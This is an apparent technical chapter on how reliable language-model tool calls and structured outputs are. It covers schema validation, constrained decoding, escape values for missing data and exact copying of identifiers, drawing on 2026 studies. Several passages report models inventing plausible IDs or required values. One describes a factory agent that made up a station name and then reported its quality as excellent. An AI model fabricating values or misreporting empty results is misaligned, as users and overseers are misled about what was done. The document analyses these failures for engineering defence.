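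### From "it validated" to "it is safe to act on"

Engineers who let software act on any valid message are relying on a longer argument, most of which usually goes unstated:

1. The record passed validation, so it satisfies every rule in the schema.
2. The program that filled in the fields normally takes the right values from the right places.
3. When that program does go wrong, the result usually breaks a rule in the schema.
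4. The values in a record that passed are therefore almost certainly right.
5. It is safe to act on a record whose values are right.

Validation establishes only that the record satisfies the schema. Even correct values may be unsafe to act on if the sender lacked permission or made the call too early, and those problems need run-time checks. The main weakness of validation is that it relies on assumptions about the program that filled in the fields.

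Those assumptions were reasonable for a conventional client, which copies the quantity from the same database column every time. If that is the wrong column, every order is wrong and somebody notices within days. The remaining faults are mostly ones like an empty column or a field renamed in an update, which tend to fail the schema check. A pass was therefore good evidence that the values were right, but much of that evidence came from the client's code.

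The probability that a valid record is wrong makes the dependence clear:

Pr(wrong | valid) = Pr(wrong) × Pr(valid | wrong) / Pr(valid)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the same schema checks records from a conventional client and from a language model. The client gets one record in 1,000 wrong and the schema catches 90% of those, so about one in 10,000 of the records that pass is wrong. The model gets one record in 20 wrong and the schema catches only 10% of those, so about one in 22 of the records that pass is wrong.

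Models seem to make mistakes that look valid. In *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) extracted the settings of satellite vibration tests from Chinese records, using language models and a conventional program that searched for fixed text patterns. When they changed the layout of the records, the conventional program found only 6.7% of the facts, but everything it returned was correct. One of the models, Qwen-plus, found all the facts but got about 2% of its values wrong. For example, it listed four sensors in a role they didn't have. A full record with a few plausible errors is harder to reject than an almost empty one.

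The model may also invent a value. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked a factory analytics agent about defects at the bonding station. The agent filled in a station name that didn't exist, the database returned no rows, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent. The call was valid because the field accepted any text. In a later experiment with free-text fields, the model made up 43% of the identifiers it supplied over 72 calls. A schema that listed the permitted station names would have excluded the invented one.

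Required fields can make the problem worse. The email about the blue ones contains no order ID, so a conventional client would stop or send an invalid record. A model can satisfy the schema by inventing an ID in the right format. Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, tested nine models, all small enough to run on one workstation, with 157 medical and biological research tools. Between 5.5% and 19.7% of the models' calls contained at least one invented value, depending on the model and its settings. When a request left out a required value, the model invented one 62.1% of the time in the worst setting and 27.6% of the time in the setting that was most accurate overall. Larger models may do this less often, and the tested models had no system prompt telling them to ask for missing values.

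An agent could still recover from a wrong call if it noticed that the result was odd. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested this by intercepting the first call in each task and swapping one argument for a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. Over 1,085 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the swap raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the altered run's calls all passed validation, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. In more than half of the tasks that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. Current agents may well recover more often, because the seven models tested were old, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, and weren't shown the tools' schemas.

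### Three kinds of misuse

*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) separates three ways a tool call can go wrong. Interface misuse is a call that breaks the declared input rules, such as an order for "a dozen" where the schema requires a number. An execution failure is a valid call that the program can't carry out in its current state, for example because the item is out of stock. Semantic misuse is a valid call that is wrong or useless for the task. It includes the order for twelve cases, but is broader than a semantic error in one message because it also covers choosing the wrong tool or repeating a failed search.

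Sigdel and Baral then asked whether a formal description of the tools reduces these failures. They gave a model simulated software faults to diagnose, with tools for searching logs, reading files and running tests. One version described the tools in prose, another used JSON Schema (the standard language for describing JSON messages), and a third used the same schemas and, when a call was invalid, returned a structured explanation of which field was wrong and why. They generated the prose and the schemas from one master description of each tool, so every version contained the same information. They measured semantic misuse by listing acceptable sequences of calls for each task and counting the valid calls that fitted none of them.

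| Average per run | Prose | JSON Schema | Schema with diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface misuse | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Execution failures | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Semantic misuse | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The schemas cut invalid calls by about a third, but semantic misuse more than tripled. The increase may be due to the step limit rather than to schemas making the model's choices worse. Each run was limited to 3 to 12 steps, so when the model avoided an invalid call, it had another step in which to make a valid but useless one.

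The pilot is weak evidence about the models that firms use. It had eight tasks and tested only Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model completed no task in any of the 276 scored runs, so the pilot can't show whether schemas help a model succeed. The lack of any benefit from diagnostics may also be peculiar to such a small model. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) found a benefit for two larger models playing text adventure games. Prose containing the same repair information worked nearly as well, which suggests that the information mattered more than the JSON format.

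### Tests on stronger models

Other comparisons use more capable models but isolate the effect of a schema less cleanly. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 309 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. The models wrote either JSON tool calls or Python code that called typed functions. With JSON, they got between 66.7% and 86.4% of the requests entirely right. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.8% in both forms, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2% with JSON to 82.8% with Python. GPT-4o, a much older model, beat GPT-5.6 Sol by almost ten points with JSON. So even recent models with typed descriptions of every function often failed to produce the expected calls. The exact rates should be read with caution, because the scoring compares simplified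 text and may reject a correct value that a model wrote differently.

An increase in valid calls doesn't bring an equal increase in correct ones. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that forcing Qwen3-8B's output to fit a schema raised its share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but its share of correct calls by only 5.5. It brought no gain for two models whose calls were already all valid.

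The most careful comparison of interfaces is *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) by Shi, Pang and Li. It compares MCP's typed tool calls with a command line, where the model types each command as text. Shi and colleagues generated both from one list of permitted actions, and converted the model's reply into the same internal form before validating and executing it. The two versions therefore had identical powers and identical checks. Six models used them for simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Three of the models show how much the results varied:

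| Score, command line / MCP | Household tasks | Shopping | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 / 20.1 | 59.5 / 64.4 | 39.5 / 35.1 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 / 95.5 | 83.0 / 83.5 | 77.5 / 75.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7 / 67.2 | 84.5 / 83.3 | 51.2 / 54.0 |

The command line scored higher in ten of the 18 combinations of model and environment, and MCP scored higher in the other eight. In 94.3% of 2,004 paired runs, the two versions at some point differed in the action chosen, in how it failed or in its result. Two runs through the same interface can also diverge, so the interface may not explain all of these differences. But the typed interface had no general advantage, and results differed greatly under identical validation. Shi and colleagues got better scores by making the model commit to an action before writing it in the required form. If the written form then failed, the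 model could correct the form but not change the action. This method raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's score by 0.8 to 9 points in all six settings they tried.

Two studies of programming agents suggest that structure improves consistency more than average success. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir et al., 2026) compared six similarly capable sets of tools over 11,700 runs and found similar success rates. But adding simple structured tools for searching, viewing and editing files to an ordinary command line made repeated success more likely. For Qwen3Coder-30B, the chance that nine attempts at a problem would all succeed rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gains were at most about three percentage points. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero et al., 2026) found that runs failed about equally often with MCP and with a command line.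 The surrounding software that feeds results back to the model affected cost much more than the choice of interface did.

There is some evidence for dropping structure. In *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, Somma, Plante and Premji (2026) asked 14 models which tools a customer's message called for. Models that wrote "yes" or "no" beside each tool in a plain list were right 62.3% of the time, compared with 47.4% for structured calls. However, two models that could hardly produce structured calls account for 627 of the 755 errors with that format. GPT-5 did about equally well both ways, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was far better with structured calls. A plain list may be a good way to choose between "ship goods" and "check stock", but the tools had no parameters, so the experiment didn't test whether a model fills in the right quantity.

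### Tying each value to its source

A system can catch errors that a schema check cannot by comparing the record with the text it came from. Wu and colleagues required the model to attach a word-for-word quotation from the test records to every value. Ordinary code then checked that the quotation appeared in the records and that its numbers and units agreed with the value. If either check failed, the code emptied the field.

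For the order about the blue ones, a model could quote "a dozen" for the quantity, and a fixed rule could convert that to 12. The model would have nothing to quote for the unit, so the code would leave that field empty. The schema requires a unit, so the validator would reject the record. If the model had been free to fill in a plausible unit instead, no schema could have caught the guess.

In Wu and colleagues' test, the quotation checks left few errors but also removed many correct values. After all the checks, every remaining value was correct in nine of ten combinations of model and input, and 99.5% were correct in the tenth. The checks emptied 61 fields, 53 of which had been correct, often because the model had shortened the quotation or chosen one that didn't contain the value. Wu and colleagues had refined some of the rules after seeing the models' errors, so results on new documents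 would probably be worse.

The quotation may also be genuine but irrelevant. The test records gave 65 g (65 times the acceleration of gravity) as the limit on how strongly any part of the equipment should shake. Qwen-plus entered this as the level at which the test must abort, a level the records never gave. The basic check passed the entry because the quoted sentence contained "65 g", and only a special rule that looked for words about aborting caught the mistake. *TASCopilot* (2026), which extracts data from physics papers, had a similar problem. A reviewer checked 60 of its records and found two with real text in the wrong field, such as an abbreviation stored as a chemical composition. In *VERDICT* (2026), which covers chemistry articles, 231 of 235 extracted numbers appeared in the source, but 15 of these were under the wrong field name.

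Failed matches are not always model errors. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) checked 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals and found 90.12% word for word in the source. More than a third of the misses came from a single field whose evidence was stored elsewhere by design. Others failed because the database put a backslash before each quotation mark.

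Quotations also don't reveal what a model has left out. When Wu and colleagues removed one of the three directions of shaking from a record, every remaining quotation was still genuine. They detected the omission by comparing the record with a second model's independent extraction of the same settings. Together with checks on units, physical plausibility and measurement files, this comparison stopped all 16 errors they had planted in the settings that the analysis used. Asking one model to review the other's answers was less reliable. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found five of Qwen-plus's seven errors, but Qwen-plus found neither of DeepSeek's two and flagged 13 correct fields. In some cases, it proposed the same 65 g abort level that it had wrongly entered before.

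Tzanis and Klontzas go further and prevent the model from writing values. Their software collects every candidate value from the request and the schema, and a model only picks among them. If a required value is missing, the software prompts the user for it. None of the 33,945 values in its calls was invented, and the best version handled 93.9% of requests entirely correctly, compared with 91.3% for the best ordinary agent. The remaining errors were wrong choices, including values from the request placed in the wrong argument.

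A schema check cannot settle what an ambiguous phrase means, even when the model must quote the source text. The quotation "3/4" supports both 4 March and 3 April. *DATUM* (Wang, 2026), a system for checking a model's reasoning about maps, also requires quotations, and Wang acknowledges that such rules "check form, not meaning". When wording is ambiguous, DATUM makes a separate typed version for each interpretation and checks them all. For example, when asked which direction a statue lies from Copenhagen's main station, it found that the answer was north if "direction" meant the compass bearing but east if it meant the larger difference in coordinates, and reported that the answer depended on the interpretation. An order system could treat the two dates in the same way and ask the customer which was meant, but DATUM's method works only for ambiguities that somebody has listed in advance.

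## Structured outputs: forcing a model's reply to fit a schema

Structured outputs stop a model from writing a bad record, whereas a validator can only reject one after the model has written it. The customer sends a schema with the prompt, and the provider's software makes the reply fit it. The usual method is constrained decoding, which at each step blocks every token that would break the schema. OpenAI introduced the feature with GPT-4o in 2024. Anthropic opened a public beta in November 2025 and made the feature generally available in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025).

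### How constrained decoding works

The software first compiles the schema into a form that it can follow character by character. For many schemas, this can be a finite automaton, a set of states with the characters that lead from each state to the next. A schema that allows brackets nested to any depth needs a grammar instead, because a finite automaton can't count an unlimited number of open brackets. The unit field of the order record needs only a tiny automaton. After the opening quotation mark, three paths spell "each", "case" and "pallet", and all three end in a closing quotation mark.

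The model computes probabilities for the next token as usual. For every token, the software then does the following:

1. It locates the current state of the automaton from the text written so far.
2. It works out which tokens are legal, meaning that the text could still become a valid record after them.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and draws a token.

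If *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, and *L* is the set of legal tokens, the new probability of a legal token is

*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*u*), summed over all *u* in *L*

Suppose a model has read "please send a dozen of the blue ones by 3/4" and has written the record as far as the opening quotation mark of the unit. With invented probabilities, the next token might look like this:

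| Next token | Model's probability | Legal | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| bottle | 0.60 | no | 0 |
| case | 0.18 | yes | 0.56 |
| each | 0.12 | yes | 0.38 |
| dozen | 0.08 | no | 0 |
| pallet | 0.02 | yes | 0.06 |

The legal tokens have a total probability of 0.32, so the software divides each of their probabilities by 0.32. The record will now certainly contain a permitted unit, but the most likely one is "case", even though the model had given a combined 72% to "bottle" and "each", which both mean single items. The rescaling ignores meaning and distributes the probability of "bottle" in proportion to what the legal tokens already had, so most of it goes to "case".

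If a model writes "pallet" as two tokens, "pal" and "let", the only legal token after "pal" is "let", so its probability becomes 1. Some software saves time by inserting forced text like this without running the model. It can insert much of the order record this way, including the field names, colons and quotation marks.

### Asking, retrying and constraining

The simplest alternative is to ask for JSON in the prompt without enforcing the format. The GDELT Project, which analyses the world's news, did this when it used Gemini to divide broadcasts into stories. Its *Using Gemini 2.5's Structured Outputs To Enforce Consistent Stable JSON Output* reports that with some prompts as many as half of the JSON objects were invalid, despite a growing library of clean-up routines. After the project switched to structured outputs, the JSON was nearly flawless.

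A system can also validate each reply and retry if the reply is invalid. If every attempt is valid with probability *v*, independently of the others, then *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *v*)ᵏ. If 90% of replies are valid, one request in 1,000 fails three times in a row. But the attempts often aren't independent. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found that the formatting faults of small models stayed much the same across three temperatures and repeated samples. A model that writes prices as text will probably do so again, unless it receives an error message that specifies what to change.

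Retrying has a statistical advantage because discarding invalid replies leaves the relative odds of the valid ones unchanged, so a valid reply *y* ends up with probability *p*(*y*) / *p*(valid). Constrained decoding can change those odds, which matters for the dispute over accuracy. But each retry requires the model to generate another whole reply.

OpenAI's older JSON mode guarantees that the output parses as JSON but not that it fits a particular schema, so the order record could still lack a quantity.

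### What the guarantee covers

A reply is guaranteed to fit the schema provided that it runs to its normal end and the software has enforced all of the schema's rules.

A reply that reaches its token limit breaks off in the middle of the record. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* and OpenAI's *Structured outputs* both tell developers to check for this. Constrained decoding occasionally causes the problem. Simon Willison quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who described confused models that endlessly generate output that the schema allows without closing the record. The customer has to wait until the reply reaches the token limit and pays for the useless tokens.

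A model may also refuse a request on safety grounds, and the refusal then overrides the schema. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic marks it in the stop reason but returns HTTP status 200, the usual code for success, so a program has to check the stop reason before it parses the text.

Anthropic also lists an exception for capitalization. Claude may capitalize a listed value differently, usually in a word that follows a space. If the warehouse added "half pallet" to its units, it might receive "half Pallet", with a normal stop reason and no error. A strict validator would reject the order even though constrained decoding had produced it. Anthropic advises ignoring capitalization when comparing such values.

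### Which schemas the software can enforce

JSON Schema is a large language, and most software enforces only part of it. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,558 real schemas from sources such as GitHub, Kubernetes configuration files and the *Washington Post*. It tested the open-source tools Guidance, Outlines, Llamacpp and XGrammar, and the services of OpenAI and Google. A schema counted as covered if the system accepted it and the resulting record passed a separate validator. The compliance rate is the share of accepted schemas that were covered. In the table, the easy GitHub schemas have 10 to 30 fields and the hard ones 100 to 500.

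| Covered (compliance rate) | Function calls | GitHub, easy | GitHub, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% (90%) | 65% (65%) | 13% (13%) |
| Guidance | 96% (98%) | 86% (96%) | 41% (69%) |
| XGrammar | 93% (93%) | 79% (87%) | 28% (41%) |
| OpenAI | 89% (100%) | 29% (97%) | 9% (100%) |

OpenAI's service rejected most of the harder schemas, but its output was nearly always valid for those it accepted. The open tools accepted far more schemas but were less reliable. Their coverage isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because Geng and colleagues ran them with a Llama model that has only one billion parameters. Google's service supported less than 1% of the schemas in six of the eight collections.

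Tools that enforce a schema can accept records the schema forbids or fail to compile the schema at all. The official JSON Schema test suite has 45 categories, each covering one feature of the language. XGrammar accepted at least one invalid record in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in one. But Guidance failed to compile at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar. For an interface, a failure to compile is much better than accepting an invalid record, because the developer finds out before any order has gone wrong.

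Constrained decoding can make a model slower or faster. On one GPU, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model took 15 to 17 milliseconds per token without constraints. It took 6 to 10 milliseconds with Guidance, which inserts forced text directly, and 30 to 47 milliseconds with Outlines. Outlines also needed 3 to 8 seconds to compile a typical schema. In Chavan's 2026 figures, Outlines took an average of 2 to 5 seconds to compile a schema, while XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed four of the five models by less than 4%.

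The coverage figures are now a historical baseline, because Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced wider JSON Schema support for all current Gemini models. In *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a developer on Google's forum still complains that the service may reject large or deeply nested schemas and that nobody has published a limit.

Providers still differ on whether they enforce ordinary rules, such as requiring an order's quantity to be above zero. OpenAI can enforce this rule during decoding, except on fine-tuned models. Anthropic can't, and it returns an error if a request contains such a limit. Most of Anthropic's software libraries avoid the error by moving the limit from the schema into the field's text description. Some then check the reply against the original schema, but at least one TypeScript helper doesn't, so an order for zero items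 could pass. Databricks' *Structured outputs* page lists rules such as maximum text length among those its service doesn't enforce.

OpenAI limits a schema to 1,000 listed values, so a warehouse with 20,000 products can't list every item code. The schema can enforce only the format of the codes, such as three letters, a hyphen and four digits.

### Valid form and correct content

Three studies from 2026 measured form and content separately, for models of different sizes. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, April 2026) tested 21 models, including open models with 8 to 358 billion parameters and hosted ones such as GPT-5.4. Each model answered questions in JSON from a text supplied with the question. The benchmark used 5,000 records based on Wikipedia, 209 on scanned documents and 115 on recorded meetings, all supplied as text. Value accuracy is the share of fields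 that exactly match the correct answer, and a reply that breaks the schema scores zero.

The best models got 83.0% of the values right on the Wikipedia records, 67.2% on the documents and 23.7% on the meetings. On the Wikipedia records, 99.97% of GPT-5.4's replies fitted the schema, but only 48.6% were right in every field. In one meeting the speakers described a target market aged 15 to 35, and a model recorded "25 to 35". The scoring is strict, so "United States" is marked wrong where the answer is "American", and a correct list is marked wrong if its order differs. Singh and colleagues turned off reasoning wherever they could, so current models with reasoning may do considerably better.

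In their main test, they only asked for JSON in the prompt. In a smaller test on the meetings, they repeated the requests to three models with the provider enforcing the schema.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, followed in May with much smaller models. The main test covered three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and 15,000 replies to short problems in arithmetic, logic, letter puzzles, object tracking and tool arguments. Ray also checked one model of 3 billion parameters. The constraint tax in the title is the accuracy lost when a model moves from a baseline *b* to a constrained format *c* on the same problems:

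tax = max(0, accuracy(*b*) − accuracy(*c*))

Chavan's study, from September, covered five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling functions.

| Test | Model | Valid, asked → enforced | Correct, asked → enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, meetings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% |
| Singh and colleagues, meetings | GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% |
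| Ray, short problems | Three small models | 61.5% → 100% | 19.7% → 11.0% |
| Ray, short problems | Qwen2.5-3B | 82.6% → 98.9% | 39.0% → 23.7% |
| Ray, calendar | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% → 100% | 91.5% → 48.0% |
| Chavan, 14 tasks, XGrammar | Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% → 100% | 77.1% → 98.6% |
| Chavan, 14 tasks, XGrammar | Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% → 100% | 87.1% → 94.3% |

For the two hosted models, enforcement barely affected the content. Invalid replies score zero, so value accuracy rises automatically when more replies are valid. Dividing value accuracy by the share of valid replies roughly removes this effect, and gives 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 21% for GPT-5.4, both with and without enforcement. The share of valid replies under enforcement is oddly low, since it should have been close to 100%. One possible cause is the limit of 2,048 tokens on each reply.

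In Ray's results, enforcing the schema lowered the share of answers that were both correct and readable by a program only from 12.0% to 11.0%, a smaller loss than the main result suggests. The loss was small because, when the prompt only asked for JSON, many correct answers came in a form that a program couldn't read. The errors changed more. Valid but wrong replies rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of the total, so enforcement mostly turned errors that a parser would have caught into errors that it would accept.

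In the calendar test, a model had to turn a meeting request into a tool call. One request was for 30 minutes with Leo, and the model booked 180. Of the 104 wrong calls under the enforced schema, 102 had a wrong duration and no other error. Masking illegal tokens can't easily explain this by itself, because it changes a reply only if the model would otherwise have written an illegal token. With the same prompt, masking can therefore lower accuracy by no more than the share of unconstrained replies that were invalid, and none of the 200 here were. Something else must have differed, perhaps a fixed order of fields or the treatment of text around the JSON. Ray warns that results can depend on the serving software, and the accuracy of one of the models changed when Ray moved it from vLLM to SGLang.

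Chavan found the opposite effect with models of similar size. Some of them had read the right price from a receipt but wrote it as text, "4.98" in quotation marks, where the schema required a number. Constrained decoding fixed this completely, but it couldn't supply an action that the model had left out. When asked to search the web and then send an email, Qwen3-0.6B called only the search, with or without constraints, and a list of one call was valid under the schema. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls, but the body of its email contained only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The test had just 14 tasks, so each was worth about seven percentage points, and small differences between the models mean little.

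Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the disagreement. Chavan's models mainly had to copy information into the right form, which a constraint helps with. Many of Ray's problems needed several steps of working, and the enforced schema left no room for them.

### Whether format constraints reduce accuracy

A constraint can reduce accuracy by shifting probability towards a worse answer that the schema allows. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the correct answer is 89000. The model is about to write "89,000", but the schema forbids the comma, and the model writes "890000" instead.

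Invented figures show how this happens. Suppose the model starts with the token "89" 90% of the time, intending to write "89,000", and with "890" 10% of the time, intending to write "89000". Both starts are legal, but the comma is not. After "89", the model gives the comma a probability of 0.98 and all legal continuations together only 0.02. If a system retried until it got a valid reply, 10% of its attempts would produce "89000" and 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8% would produce another valid reply, so about 85% of its valid replies would be "89000". Under constrained decoding, 90% of replies start with "89" and must then continue in a way the model considered very unlikely, because the mask checks only whether the next token can lead to a valid record, not how likely the model is to write that record.

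The other cause is that the model has too few tokens to reason with. It does a limited amount of computation for each token, and a schema with a single short answer field limits the number of tokens. *The Format Tax* (2026) cites a proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model without reasoning tokens, restricted to a finite set of outputs, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however large the input. Letting the model write out its working first removes this restriction.

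*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) expresses the remedy as a formula. If *q* is the question, *R* the reasoning, *A* the answer and *F* the format, ordinary constrained decoding gives

*P*(*A* | *q*, *F*) = Σ *P*(*A* | *R*, *q*, *F*) *P*(*R* | *q*, *F*), summed over all *R*

The required format affects the model's reasoning as well as its answer, so the software may block sound reasoning because of a trivial formatting error. The proposed method lets the model reason without constraints and applies the format only to the answer. The reasoning *R* then depends on the question *q* but not on the format *F*, so *P*(*R* | *q*) replaces *P*(*R* | *q*, *F*).

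Ray tested this idea on four small models. They answered correctly in 26.8% of cases when the format had only an answer field, 36.5% when it also had a field for a short rationale, and 40.7% when they solved the problem first and put the answer into JSON afterwards. All the answers produced the third way were valid. The test had only 20 examples of each kind of problem, so Ray treats the results as guidance for design. In the calendar test, converting to JSON afterwards also kept the original 91.5% accuracy, but only because ordinary code repackaged the same replies.

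Researchers have disagreed about how schemas affect performance overall since 2024, when Tam and colleagues reported that models did worse when they had to reason inside a JSON schema. Will Kurt, who works on constrained decoding, blamed poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues then ran similar tasks on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, placing a reasoning field before the answer field. With all four open constrained-decoding tools, the model did at least as well on every task as it did without constraints. On school maths problems, its accuracy was 80.1% without constraints and between 81.6% and 83.8% with them, depending on the tool.

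*The Format Tax* helps explain the conflicting results by separating the request for a format from its enforcement. When the prompt already asks for JSON, turning on constrained decoding makes little difference. Most of the loss comes from asking for the format in the prompt. *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026) argues that constrained decoding should do no harm when the prompt and the expected format match the grammar, because it then excludes only invalid replies. In its experiments with matched prompts, constrained decoding consistently beat unconstrained decoding. The paper agrees that reasoning inside JSON can be worse than reasoning freely.

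The theoretical argument is slightly too strong, since the 89,000 example shows that excluding invalid text can also change the odds among valid answers. But a good prompt makes invalid text rare, which leaves little probability to shift. For anything that software has to read, the evidence now favours constrained decoding over asking for JSON and parsing the reply, provided the model can reason first. But this evidence comes mostly from small or older models, and the size of any remaining loss on the newest ones is uncertain.

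A developer needs to check where the reasoning will appear in the output. OpenAI's models write fields in the order of the schema, so a reasoning field helps only if it comes before the answer. Anthropic puts required fields before optional ones, so an optional reasoning field would come after a required answer, too late to influence it. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal. Its grammar doesn't apply to Claude's separate thinking, which can run as long as necessary before the constrained reply begins.

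### When the right value is "unknown"

Letting the model reason first doesn't help when the input lacks a required value. The email about the blue ones gives no unit. If the schema requires a unit and allows only three, constrained decoding leaves the model no way to write that the unit is missing.

*PhantomFill* (2026) measures how often models invent a value when the input can't answer the question. It changes only the format of the reply, from free prose, to a schema with an explicit escape value, to a schema with required fields and no escape. With required fields, nine open models made up an answer in 60% to 100% of trials, and Claude Sonnet did so in 90%. One model filled in a required sentiment field in all 40 trials. A written instruction made no difference for four of the six models that received it. The subject also mattered. Claude Sonnet invented a crowd in 90% of trials but always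 refused to invent an individual customer.

This is a serious problem for safety tests that use free text. A model that reliably answers "I don't know" in conversation may invent an answer when its reply to the same question has to fit a schema. OpenAI's documentation similarly warns that a model can hallucinate when it tries to fit unrelated input to a schema, and suggests instructing the model in the prompt to return empty values in that case. The *PhantomFill* results suggest that the schema also needs a way to mark an answer as missing.

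The smallest change is to make the field nullable, so that the model can write null, JSON's value for "nothing here". OpenAI requires every field to be present but accepts null as an alternative type. If the field has a list of permitted values, the list has to include null too. OpenAI's example of a nullable temperature unit lists only "F" and "C", so a validator that followed the JSON Schema standard would reject null there. A list of permitted values can also include "unknown". Google's service lets the model omit an optional field. In Google's example, a cookie recipe gives no preparation time, and the sample reply leaves that field out (Google's *Structured outputs* page shows the full schema).

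The warehouse needs a unit before it can ship anything, so its schema should be stricter than the model's. The model can fill in a draft that allows null, and ordinary code can then check the draft against the warehouse's schema and send incomplete orders to a person. If the model had to use the strict schema, it would have to guess any missing value before anyone had seen that it was missing.

An explicit error variant goes further. The schema offers the model two kinds of reply, a complete order or a statement that it can't complete one. For the blue ones, the second might be:

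```json
{
  "result": {
    "kind": "needs_clarification",
    "missing": ["order_id", "unit"],
    "unclear": ["ship_by"]
  }
}
```

Google's documentation uses the same technique to sort messages into spam and other content, with different fields for each. OpenAI supports it only inside a field, so the example has an outer "result" field. Unlike with nullable fields, the receiving program never gets a half-finished order that looks complete.

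Provider limits discourage some of these designs. Anthropic allows at most 24 optional fields and 16 fields with alternative types across all the enforced schemas in a request, because each one makes the grammar much larger. If a schema is too complex, it advises making fields required where possible and having Claude fill in a default where there is a reasonable one. This is fine for a field such as the language of an invoice, but if an order didn't give a unit, Claude would write "each" and the output wouldn't show that the unit had been missing.

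An escape value helps only if the model recognises that information is missing. If it reads "a dozen" as one case of twelve, it is unlikely to write null.

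## Exact copying: passing identifiers and tokens through unchanged

When a conventional order system reserves stock, it receives a reservation ID and sends it on with the shipping request. The system copies the ID in memory, so the bytes stay the same. Few API contracts mention exact copying, because programmers have had little reason to doubt it. A language model doing the same job reads the ID in one reply and generates it again in the next call, predicting each token.

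If a model gets each token right with probability 1 − *ε*, independently of the others, it copies *n* tokens perfectly with probability (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. At an error rate of one in 10,000 tokens, it gets a five-token ID wrong about once in 2,000 copies, but a 5,000-token list wrong about 39% of the time. Ordinary training doesn't aim at perfect long copies. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that training minimizes the average error per token, and that rewarding a model for conciseness may push it towards summarizing long data.

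### What one wrong character does

If a model miscopies order ID SO-48213 as SO-48218, the new ID still fits the schema. If the firm numbers its orders in sequence, the new ID probably belongs to another customer's order. The warehouse then ships or cancels the wrong order, and nothing returns an error. The chance that a random copying error goes unnoticed is roughly the share of possible IDs that are in use. Adding a check digit makes such errors easier to detect. Payment card numbers, for example, end in a digit computed from the others, and verifying it catches any single wrong digit.

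A signed web address has much better protection. A storage service might issue one so that a carrier can download a delivery label without logging in. The service computes a signature from the address and a secret key, and attaches it to the address. When a request arrives, the service recomputes the signature and refuses the request if the two differ. Changing even one character makes them differ, so the check also catches changes that look harmless, such as "/" in place of its encoded form "%2F".

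A login token is often a long random string that the server looks up among its active sessions. If tokens have 128 random bits and a billion are in use, a random error has about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of producing another valid token, so the server will refuse the altered one. Many services return the same error for an expired token, so the caller may not learn what went wrong. Silent errors are mainly a danger with plain business identifiers, which are not designed to resist forgery.

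### ContractBench

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ContractBench*, measured how well agents handle such values. They define an observation contract as

*C* = (*o*, *t*₀, *τ*, *π*)

where *o* is the artifact (the value that a tool returned), *t*₀ is its time of issue, *τ* is its lifetime, and *π* is a test that gives 1 if a value is intact and 0 otherwise. An agent that submits the value *o*′ at time *t*′ satisfies the contract if

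*t*₀ ≤ *t*′ < *t*₀ + *τ* and *π*(*o*′) = 1.

The two conditions are independent. An agent can replace an expired link with a fresh one and then miscopy the fresh one.

The benchmark's 33 tasks imitate common uses of web APIs, such as downloading from signed addresses, renewing login tokens and waiting when a service limits the rate of requests. Each task has a small server with a virtual clock, so network delays don't affect the deadlines. The server checks values by comparing their SHA-256 hashes, short fingerprints that change if any byte of the input changes. Ordinary code scores the run from the server's log, not from the agent's own report of success. Wang and colleagues confirmed that every task is solvable by writing a reference program that passes it.

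Each of the 38 models attempted all 33 tasks three times, for 99 runs per model. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 77.8% of its runs. The table also shows results for the five tasks that mainly test exact values and the four that mainly test timing.

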